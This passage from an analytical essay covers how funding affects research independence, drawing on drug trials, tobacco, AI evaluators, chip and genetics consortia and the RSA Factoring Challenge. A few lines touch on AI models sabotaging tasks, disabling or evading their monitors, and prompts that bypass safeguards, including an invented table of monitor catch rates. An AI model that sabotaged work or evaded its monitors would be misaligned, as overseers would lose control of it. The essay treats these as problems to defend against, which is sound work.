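| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

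A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this figure as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed.

On most of the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss some bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives their list of ways this bias could arise, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. For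 example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise flawless trial.

Company-funded trials may also succeed more often for an innocent reason, if companies mostly pay to test products that earlier research suggests will work. This could account for some of the 1.27, but it doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their results less closely.

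### Tobacco research

Barnes and Bero found a much larger difference in 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 75.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that the authors with industry links were 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion. The figure is really an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

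Authors with industry links: 29 / 2 = 14.5

Other authors: 10 / 65 ≈ 0.15

In one group, 94% of the articles reached the conclusion, compared with 13% in the other, so it was about seven times as common. The odds ratio was about 94 and fell only to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for differences such as the quality of the articles, so quality didn't explain the gap.

The comparison can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. This may make little difference to readers, since the industry's money gave one side more reviews either way. Three quarters of the 106 articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so most readers couldn't have taken the funding into account.

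The industry's research council worked more subtly. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to help find out whether smoking was dangerous. A board of respected scientists reviewed grant applications. Over four decades the council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on basic research into heredity, viruses and the biology of cancer.

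Much of this was good science, and the council didn't need anyone to falsify data. A sound study of inherited cancer risk doesn't show whether cigarettes cause cancer, but it let the companies say that scientists were still looking for the answer. The industry's lawyers also chose some "special projects" without the board's review, partly for use in lawsuits. In a survey of scientists who had grants from the council in 1989, the great majority believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The money had kept many of them working on other subjects while hardly affecting what they believed about smoking.

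Readers could have checked every result in a paper funded by the council and found nothing wrong. They can detect bias in the choice of questions only by looking at all of a funder's grants together and asking which obvious studies are missing.

### What researchers have shown about AI

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They looked at professors working on AI at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They didn't compare the findings of professors who had taken the money with those of professors who hadn't, so they didn't establish that the money affected results.

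Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured the companies' resources in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures help explain who gets to choose the research questions, but they don't show whether the findings are biased.

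Critics of the evaluators have mostly documented ties as well. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that promotes independent evaluation. It describes a revolving door between evaluators, labs and charities connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has given a lot of money to AI safety. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

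Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these people. These connections are a good reason for METR to be careful about whom it assigns to which company, but they aren't evidence that it has softened a finding. METR's tests of OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 found flaws that the company would surely have preferred not to have.

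The direction the bias would take is also harder to predict in AI than in medicine. A drug company wants to hear that its drug works. A lab wants to hear that its model is safe, but it may also like a report that the model is extremely capable, even if the report presents this as a danger. Philanthropists who worry about catastrophe may be more willing to fund groups that report alarming findings. An evaluator funded by both a lab and these philanthropists might feel pressure in both directions.

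There doesn't seem to be a study, as of late 2026, that does for AI safety what Lundh and colleagues did for medicine. Someone could collect evaluations of similar behaviour in similar models, have readers score the conclusions without knowing who paid, and then compare them by funder. It would take a lot of evaluations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 76% favourable, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group would need:

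n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.24) / (0.76 − 0.60)² ≈ 130

The Alignment Project's first awards and the AI Safety Fund's second round together cover 71 projects, many of which don't evaluate a model. So far no one has proven bias in AI safety research, mostly because no one has tested for it.

### When nobody else will pay

Outside researchers could refuse the labs' money as a precaution, but then some of the work might not happen. In December 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for philanthropists who would commit at least a million dollars a year over the long term, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time that could have gone to testing models. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators still need a viable business model.

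Evaluators also have to pay people who could work at a lab. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder says METR competes directly with the labs for staff because its staff have to follow increasingly complicated arguments about how the labs train their models.

METR has shown that an evaluator can raise this kind of money elsewhere. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). But METR is unusually well known, and a new group probably couldn't do the same. Miles Brundage's institute AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

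Philanthropic funding can also come from people with financial ties to AI labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. Tallinn's stake is public, but readers of a report shouldn't have to research every donor's investments when the evaluator could list them.

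FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on donations partly so it can work on areas that for-profit developers neglect.

A lab-funded study is usually better than no study, as long as readers know the lab funded it. A report of a serious fault is especially convincing because the researchers had a reason not to find one. Reassuring results deserve more suspicion, but they are the ones people most want to rely on when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

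### What each safeguard prevents

Letting a separate body choose projects, as the Alignment Project does, makes it harder for a lab to pick a friendly researcher, but the lab can still influence the research question. The tobacco council also had a scientific board, but the companies had set up the council and could fund work their lawyers favoured outside the board's process. A separate selection body needs to choose what is studied as well as who is funded, and the funder shouldn't have a second budget for projects the body turned down.

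A guarantee of publication prevents a lab from suppressing results, provided it takes effect before anyone has seen them. It should also set a deadline, or the lab could delay an unfavorable result until the model was obsolete. The guarantee doesn't prevent bad study design, so it works best when researchers also publish the design beforehand.

Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias but doesn't remove it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of the trials that made their full protocol (the detailed trial plan) available and 84.0% of those that didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that openness about methods made results less favourable.

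An evaluator who refuses payment may still hope for future access or a job. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company he is evaluating, at four times his salary plus shares. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's check on employment would miss a pending offer like this, as well as recent employment and past consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that evaluators who used to work at a lab may still own shares they haven't been able to sell. Evaluation organisations could deal with much of this by banning employees from moving to a company within a year of evaluating it, but that would make hiring even harder for organisations that already compete with the labs for staff.

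With mixed funding, no single donor can close a project by leaving. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those that also had other funders, which is still high. The two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment, so it isn't clear that the other funders caused the difference.

The funders also need to have different interests from one another. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that technology companies helped found. Its *Transparency and Governance* says it treats its main corporate funding as general support, which donors can't tie to particular work. This protects individual projects, but having more AI companies as donors doesn't help much if they would all dislike the same finding.

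### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, combines most of these safeguards. It opened in 1980, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers each had reason to distrust research the other had paid for. The EPA provides about half of the institute's core funding, and vehicle makers provide the rest.

Its work on a study goes roughly like this:

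1. The institute consults both sponsors and others about its research plan, but its own board is responsible for it.
2. A research committee of independent scientists chooses the projects and oversees them.
3. A separate review committee, which had no part in choosing the project, examines the finished report.
4. The institute publishes the report with the reviewers' commentary, whatever the result.

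Splitting the committees matters because people who chose a project have a reason to think it went well. Publishing the commentary also limits spin, since the same document gives readers a second opinion on the evidence.

The institute's best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study. Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it introduced limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

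Harvard and the critics needed someone both sides would believe. Harvard agreed to open its data to a team that the institute would choose, and the institute picked one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked the computer files against original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and got 28% instead of Harvard's 26%.

Krewski's team next tested the link between pollution and deaths by using other statistical models and adding factors that the Harvard researchers had left out. The link held. The team also reanalysed a larger study from the American Cancer Society and found complications, including a strong association between sulphur dioxide and deaths. In both studies the risk seemed higher for people with less education. The institute published this work in 2000, with comments from a separate panel of reviewers.

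Vehicle makers had helped to pay for a reanalysis that supported stricter limits on pollution. This is good evidence that they couldn't control the outcome, but the EPA was also a sponsor, and it got the answer it needed. The institute later published corrections that made pollution look less dangerous. In 2002 a team it funded at Johns Hopkins University discovered that default settings in the team's statistical software had exaggerated the effect of daily pollution on deaths. The estimated increase in deaths for each 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and to 0.21% with a different method.

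Its two main sponsors tend to prefer errors in opposite directions, so findings biased towards one would upset the other. The AI Safety Fund has several donors, but its four company donors all benefit when frontier models look safe. A fund that copied the two-sponsor arrangement more closely would get half its money from labs and half from a body that suffers when the models are unsafe, such as a regulator or a group of insurers.

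A harder problem in copying the institute for AI is that the company under study owns the models and usually the records. Scientists can measure the air in Ohio without a car company's permission, and the disputed records belonged to a university. An AI version of the institute could choose its own projects and reviewers and still depend on the labs for access to what it studies.

### How METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are paid

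METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have made different decisions about what to accept from the companies they examine. The table draws on METR's funding policy, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and the terms Transluce announced for its OpenAI pilot.

| Evaluator | Payment from labs | Other help from labs | Rules on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
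| METR | None | Model access and "significant free tokens" | Refuses donations from employees of frontier labs; discloses remaining conflicts in its reports |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for a fair market rate | Tools and computing for its OpenAI assessment | Pay can't depend on the result; no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates; staff with a financial interest stand aside |
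| Transluce, OpenAI pilot | None | Computing, devices and workspace | Will document its working conditions under AEF-1 |

METR does not take money from AI companies and never has, so no company can punish it by stopping payment. But companies do give it free use of their models, which is worth money, and METR relies on this for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a lab withdrew free access, METR would have to pay for it or do less work.

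Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry with fair pay, much as financial auditors and safety inspectors charge the companies they inspect. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable findings, and the ban on side grants stops a lab from adding an informal bonus. An evaluator who wants to be hired again can still be influenced by the fee. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Apollo's rules would forbid some arrangements of this kind, but they don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one lab. A cap of, say, 20% would make losing a client less damaging.

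Apollo, which had operated as a project of a nonprofit, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. A corporation can have shareholders, so readers now have reason to ask who owns Apollo as well as who pays it.

METR bans donations from lab employees, while AVERI favors accepting them. Brundage welcomes them because these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. An employee who pays for audits of their own industry is unlikely to want lenient ones. But many lab employees own shares in their company, and enforcing METR's ban is simpler than guessing each donor's motives.

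None of these policies can stop a lab from choosing a different evaluator next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between labs and evaluators, with no uniform rules to protect the latter. Reuters reported for The Indian Express that the labs had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single lab.

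Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to approve reports until they have built a working relationship. Anthropic can therefore block a new firm's first reports, when the firm has the most reason to please it.

Labs could reduce this pressure by promising access for several years at a time and letting an outside body decide any dispute about ending it early. In the earlier example, the evaluator's expected loss of $900,000 came entirely from the higher chance of losing future work. If the report couldn't change that chance, the expected loss would be zero. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR was already asking for formal commitments on access when its work with the labs consisted of informal pilots.

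## Rivals that shared early research: computer chips and genetics

Competing vehicle makers jointly funded the Health Effects Institute. Precompetitive research is research that rivals share because it comes before the products they compete on. Chip makers and drug companies have done a lot of it, and economists have tried to measure some of its effects.

### Universities and shared machines

In 1982 Intel co-founder Robert Noyce and other executives set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), through which American chip companies jointly pay for university research. The founders wanted to help the United States catch up with Japanese companies, which had made huge gains in the previous few years, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation*.

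The companies shared the cost and the findings but kept their chip designs and factory methods to themselves. Logar, Anadon and Narayanamurti (2014), in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, say the SRC kept its members satisfied partly by training thousands of graduate students to work for them, keeping overheads low and focusing on what the industry needed. Companies that keep paying presumably think the research is worth the money, but that doesn't show how much of it universities would have done anyway.

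In 1987, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who spent six to 30 months in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment there and passed on what it learned. One early goal was to shrink the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns.

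SEMATECH couldn't design or sell chips, so it never competed with its members, who could do any other research privately. At first, members had exclusive use of its knowledge for two years, after which other American companies could license it cheaply. Equipment makers that SEMATECH had helped also had to wait a year before selling the resulting machines to non-members. Non-members and equipment makers disliked this delay so much that SEMATECH suspended it in 1991. It also dropped the two-year rule, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

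SEMATECH's fees were hard on small companies. A company with $50 million in sales would pay 2% of that, while one with $3 billion would pay 0.5%. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers. It spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

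### Why SEMATECH's members may have spent less on research

Suppose 14 companies each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine. If they test it once and share the results, total spending falls from $140 million to $10 million, and every company learns as much as before. Irwin and Klenow call this the "sharing" hypothesis. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, a consortium raises spending because companies agree to pay for research they would otherwise have left to someone else.

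To find out which effect was larger, they compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members. They estimated an equation of this form:

research spending / sales = a × (SEMATECH member or not) + b × (last year's research spending / sales) + adjustments for company, year and age

Most of their estimates of a were between −1.0 and −1.8 percentage points. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6% of that on research. With a at −1.4, they would have spent 12% without SEMATECH:

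$20.7 billion × (12.0% − 10.6%) ≈ $300 million

That is about 9% of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing was the better explanation. They thought this weakened the case for a government subsidy, since companies already have a reason to do the same research more cheaply. They couldn't tell whether SEMATECH had made its members more productive.

The $300 million figure is much less certain than it looks. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips. One published estimate, a fall of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise and changed a lot depending on which companies and years they included. They still thought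 the data suggested that members had cut their research somewhat.

Sharing can also increase research. Suppose a company must spend $60 million on preliminary work and $50 million on its own project to earn $100 million. It would lose $10 million, so it doesn't start. If two companies split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million in total and makes a $20 million profit, so two projects go ahead instead of none.

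The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members is that they contributed more money after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This doesn't show whether taxpayers got good value during the subsidised years.

### A red entry in the chip roadmap

To share research, companies first have to agree on what they need. The American chip industry's trade association organised its first roadmap in 1992, and industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. For the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), 839 experts volunteered their time. Just over half worked for chip makers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. They set out what the industry would have to achieve over the next 15 years to keep shrinking its chips:

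| Year of production | Half the distance between lines on a memory chip | Gate length in a processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 nm | 65 nm |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 37 nm |
| 2007 | 65 nm | 25 nm |
| 2010 | 45 nm | 18 nm |
| 2016 | 22 nm | 9 nm |

More detailed tables gave the requirements for each part of the manufacturing process, with cells colored by whether a solution was known. White meant manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. The contributors called the point where the red cells began the "Red Brick Wall", and thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003. They listed possible solutions only as examples and endorsed none, because they didn't want to discourage other ideas.

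One requirement behind the wall was the thickness of the gate insulator, the thin layer between a transistor's gate and the silicon underneath. The voltage on the gate turns the transistor's current on or off. For almost 40 years manufacturers had based the insulator on silicon dioxide and made it thinner as transistors shrank. Once it was thinner than about 2 nanometres, too many electrons leaked through, which wasted power and heated the chip.

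A good transistor needs high capacitance between the gate and the silicon. Capacitance depends on the insulator's thickness, t, and on a property of the material called its dielectric constant, k:

capacitance is proportional to k / t

Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9. A material with six times that k could be six times as thick and give the same capacitance, so a 6-nanometre layer could replace a 1-nanometre one and leak far less. Engineers therefore wanted a "high-k" material, but the candidates had defects that trapped electric charge and made transistors unreliable.

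The roadmap set a target of a layer equivalent to about 1.5 nanometres of silicon dioxide by 2003–2005, as Suehle, Vogel and colleagues note in *Challenges of High-[kappa] Gate Dielectrics for Future MOS Devices*. A slide by Monroe (2000) quotes the roadmap's 1999 edition, which listed as one of the difficult challenges before 2005 that production-ready high-k materials "will not be available".

In Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), Carlton Osburn of North Carolina State University says the 1997 edition had already drawn wide attention to the problem. That year SEMATECH and the SRC jointly funded a centre at his university, which he directed. Researchers from 14 universities evaluated hundreds of combinations of materials for the insulator and the gate, and Osburn says the centre played a pivotal role in identifying hafnium oxides as the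 best candidates.

SEMATECH also worked with universities and equipment suppliers on the problem for eight years. In April 2005 it announced a hafnium-based transistor that met the roadmap's targets for chips due in 2010 on insulator thickness and electron mobility (how fast electrons move through the silicon), according to *Engineers Achieve Breakthroughs Enabling Implementation of High-k Dielectrics* (2005). Its engineers still had to control the voltage at which the transistor switched on. Intel launched a processor with a hafnium-based insulator in November 2007. In *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research*, Intel claims that the new materials cut leakage through the gate more than 25-fold in one type of transistor and more than 1,000-fold in the other.

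Companies revealed little by naming this problem, because every leading chip maker would face the same physical limits and its engineers already knew it. A red cell described the whole industry's position, so it didn't show how far Intel was ahead of IBM or suggest that any product on sale was faulty. The profit lost to rivals and the legal damage, both terms in the condition for when a lab publishes, would have been close to zero.

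The valuable secret was how to make the new transistor. Bell Labs, IBM and Intel had worked on high-k materials in secret before the joint research began, though an SRC executive told Physics Today that "no one [company] had it all". In 2008 manufacturers were still hiding their exact recipes. Their methods also differed, with Intel adding the metal gate late in the process and IBM early. Even SEMATECH gave details of its later results only to members, according to *Sematech Reveals Details on Practical High-K Metal Gate Systems* (2007).

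It is hard to say how much the roadmap sped up progress. Intel started its own research around 1996 and might have succeeded without a public target. The roadmap was probably more useful to universities and equipment suppliers, who would otherwise have had to guess what chip makers would want to buy in ten years.

### Merck's public collection of gene sequences

Drug companies had a different reason to share. In the early 1990s, they feared that someone else would own human genetic information they all needed.

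Active genes leave copies of themselves in a cell. An expressed sequence tag (EST) is a short piece of one of these copies, usually a few hundred letters long. It can identify a gene without revealing what the gene does. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed to invest $125 million in Human Genome Sciences. The deal gave SmithKline Beecham privileged access to a large private collection of ESTs. Incyte sold subscriptions to its own collection. Human Genome Sciences and Incyte were also applying for patents.

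Merck, one of SmithKline's competitors, responded in 1994 by paying Washington University in St Louis to produce ESTs and put them in a public database, with no head start for Merck. The project, called the Merck Gene Index, aimed to publish several hundred thousand ESTs within a couple of years. Hillier and colleagues (1996) described the first 280,000, and the total had passed 800,000 by 1998. Each EST needed only one quick reading, so the project probably cost Merck millions or low tens of millions of dollars, at a time when the company was spending over $1 billion a year on research.

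This was generous, and it was also good business. Once a sequence was public, it was much harder for anyone else to claim it as a new invention. The free collection also reduced the advantage of SmithKline's expensive one. Merck kept private its ideas about which genes mattered in which diseases and the chemical compounds it was testing, and it could still patent any drug it discovered.

EST patents turned out to be less of a threat than they had seemed. In 2005 an American appeals court upheld the rejection of a patent on maize ESTs because the applicant couldn't show a specific use for them. Merck couldn't have known in 1994 that the courts would rule this way.

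### The SNP Consortium

Ten drug companies used a similar strategy together in 1999. A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. If a variant is more common among patients who react badly to a drug, a gene near it may be involved. Researchers need a dense map of SNPs to search for such genes. Several companies were building private maps and seeking patents.

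A map with many owners could have been very expensive to use. If each owner charged $1,000 per SNP, to take an invented price, a study of 150,000 SNPs would cost $150 million in licences. Each drug company instead paid $3 million to the SNP Consortium, a nonprofit, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, added $14 million:

10 × $3 million + $14 million = $44 million

The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs (places where people's DNA differs by one letter) within two years and map the positions of 150,000. Academic centres in the United States and Britain did most of the work. They broke up pooled DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry, read many overlapping pieces and compared them to find SNPs. They then located each SNP on the draft human genome.

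The consortium released its data to members and everyone else at the same time. It filed patent applications only to prove when it had found the SNPs, so that others couldn't patent them, and it didn't intend to enforce any patents. The companies didn't share their patients' records, their results linking SNPs to diseases or their work on new drugs.

In February 2001 the consortium and the public Human Genome Project published a joint map of 1.42 million SNPs. The consortium had contributed about a million of the candidate SNPs, more than three times its target, at roughly $44 each. Faster and cheaper sequencing contributed to this result, along with good management. The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, built on the map to study which variants people tend to inherit together.

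Later research gives some idea of how much private ownership might have held back genetics research. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and kept under restrictive contracts for up to two years. Scientists did 20–30% less research and product development on these genes than on comparable genes that had been public from the start. But Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had little effect on later research. The drug companies may therefore have been right to want a free database but too worried about patents. Neither study measures the effect of the SNP Consortium.

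### Whether alignment meets the same conditions

Chip makers and drug companies shared research when they faced a common obstacle, expected to make their profits from other work, trusted whoever managed the research, and knew who would own the results. Alignment research meets some of these conditions better than others.

Frontier labs share some obstacles. All of them will need to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, and a lab reveals very little by saying so. Admitting that its current model disables its monitors is much riskier.

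Labs could avoid some of this risk by agreeing on targets for future models, as the chip makers did. The numbers and colours in this example are invented:

| Requirement | Current models | Next generation | Generation after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage attempts that a monitor catches | 90%, white | 99%, yellow | 99.9%, red |
| False alarms per 1,000 honest tasks | 10, white | 5, red | 1, red |

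A lab could endorse this table without revealing how well its own monitor works. University researchers would learn that false alarms are an urgent problem and could start working on it before the next models exist. Chip engineers can measure an insulator's thickness directly, but a monitor might catch every planted sabotage attempt and still miss the kind that a capable model would invent. The labs would therefore have to revise the tests often, and a white cell would be weaker evidence of success than it was for chips.

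The second condition, that companies make their profits elsewhere, is harder to meet. No drug company in the SNP Consortium relied on selling SNPs for its profits. Even in chips, the benefits depended on what a company sold. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan, who found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which put chips in their own computers. The announcements had little effect on the share prices of members that mainly sold chips.

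Alignment methods can become part of what a lab sells, as training on human preferences did. Labs will probably find it easier to share tests, examples of failures and ways to detect sabotage. These can still have commercial value, but customers are less likely to choose a chatbot because of them.

Labs could create a neutral manager. The SNP Consortium was a separate nonprofit with a charity among its funders, and SEMATECH couldn't compete with its members. The AI Safety Fund lost some of its independence from the labs when their industry body took it over. A neutral manager doesn't guarantee members equal influence, since Irwin and Klenow note that larger companies reputedly had more say over SEMATECH's research.

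Competition law can allow rivals to run a joint project. In 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which gave registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust law. AI labs could probably use it for joint work on monitoring, but it is less likely to protect an agreement to delay their products.

The chip consortium SEMATECH at first gave its members early access to its work, while the SNP Consortium in genetics gave everyone its data at once. The SNP Consortium's approach suits most safety tests better, because AI models built by companies outside the consortium can also harm people. But some results, such as a list of prompts that get past every lab's safeguards, would help an attacker as much as a developer. Members would need to agree beforehand who could see these results and for how long.

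### When other people bear the harm

The chip makers had to solve the gate problem on their roadmap because customers wouldn't buy phones that ran hot and drained their batteries. An AI lab can often sell a model before anyone has solved the relevant alignment problem, and people who aren't its customers may suffer most of the harm. A red cell in an alignment roadmap would therefore warn labs of a problem but wouldn't stop them from selling the model, unless regulators, insurers or large customers refused to accept models that missed the target.

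This also affects how much labs would contribute. SEMATECH charged a compulsory fee because members would otherwise have been tempted to let others pay. A similar fee of 1% of sales would have cost Anthropic about $170 million for the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times the value of the whole Alignment Project. With SEMATECH's cap, Anthropic would have paid $15 million for the year.

If SEMATECH's members saved $300 million by not repeating one another's tests, the drop in their own research was efficient. A similar drop among AI labs would be riskier, because labs that all relied on one test for deception would share its errors. A safety consortium could reduce this risk by paying several teams to work independently on the most important problems, and by requiring members not to cut their own safety research when they join.

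## Companies that opened a problem to everyone: cryptography, film ratings and malaria

The SNP Consortium chose who did the work but gave everyone the results. Some companies have gone further and published a problem or dataset for anyone to work on. The encryption company RSA Data Security did this with a list of numbers in 1991, Netflix with film ratings in 2006, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) with chemical compounds in 2010.

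### RSA's list of numbers

RSA Data Security sold products based on the RSA cryptosystem, an encryption method invented in 1977. Each user publishes a very large number, n, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use n to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can read it. An attacker who could factor n, meaning find the primes, could read every message encrypted with it.

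The company and its customers needed to know how large n had to be. In March 1991, Kaliski (1991) announced in *RSA Factoring Challenge* that the company would pay people to factor numbers like the ones in its products. The numbers ranged from 100 decimal digits, which experts could already factor, to 500, which nobody could. The company generated them on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so even its staff didn't know the factors. It also barred employees and their relatives from winning.

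The company put $1,750 into the prize fund every quarter. Whoever factored the smallest number that quarter got four sevenths of the fund, and unawarded money carried over. If nobody won for the first three quarters of a year, a winner in the fourth would receive:

4/7 × (4 × $1,750) = $4,000

Favouring the smallest number kept attention on the limit of what people could factor. In 2001 the company added eight numbers with much larger fixed prizes, from $10,000 for one of 576 bits (binary digits) to $200,000 for one of 2,048. Trei (2001), an employee, wrote in *RSA Security announces new Factoring Challenges* that the company hoped the new challenges would spur new research.

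The names are confusing because the older ones count decimal digits and most of the newer ones count bits:

| Number | Size in bits | Date factored | Prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 330 | April 1991 | $1,000 |
| RSA-140 | 463 | February 1999 | $17,226 |
| RSA-155 | 512 | August 1999 | $9,383 |
| RSA-576 | 576 | December 2003 | $10,000 |
| RSA-640 | 640 | November 2005 | $20,000 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | None |
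| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | None |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | None |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | None |

The company ended the contest in 2007, having paid $30,000 of the $635,000 it had offered in 2001. It said the industry now understood the strength of common encryption methods much better, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Researchers kept working through the list after the prizes ended. The money probably mattered less to them than having a standard set of targets, which let other experts easily compare a new record with the last one.

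### Why factoring suits a contest

The best methods for factoring large numbers look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by n. Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues (2010), in *Factorization of a 768-bit RSA modulus*, explain the idea, which also works on small numbers such as 1,649:

1. 41² = 1,681, which leaves a remainder of 32. 43² = 1,849, which leaves 200.
2. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
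3. 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
4. 114 − 80 = 34, and the largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17.
5. 1,649 / 17 = 97.

Finding enough useful remainders for a number with hundreds of digits takes a huge amount of computing. Factoring RSA-250 took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, with the work spread across tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Checking the answer takes one multiplication, such as 17 × 97 = 1,649, which a computer can do for RSA-250 in far less than a second. In 1991 the company was checking entries automatically by email.

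Checking a proposed factor doesn't require knowing how the contestant found it. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and said it divided RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained that anyone could confirm this by division, but wrongly suggested that Lu had been trying primes at random. Six days later Lu published his method, a known algorithm called the number field sieve.

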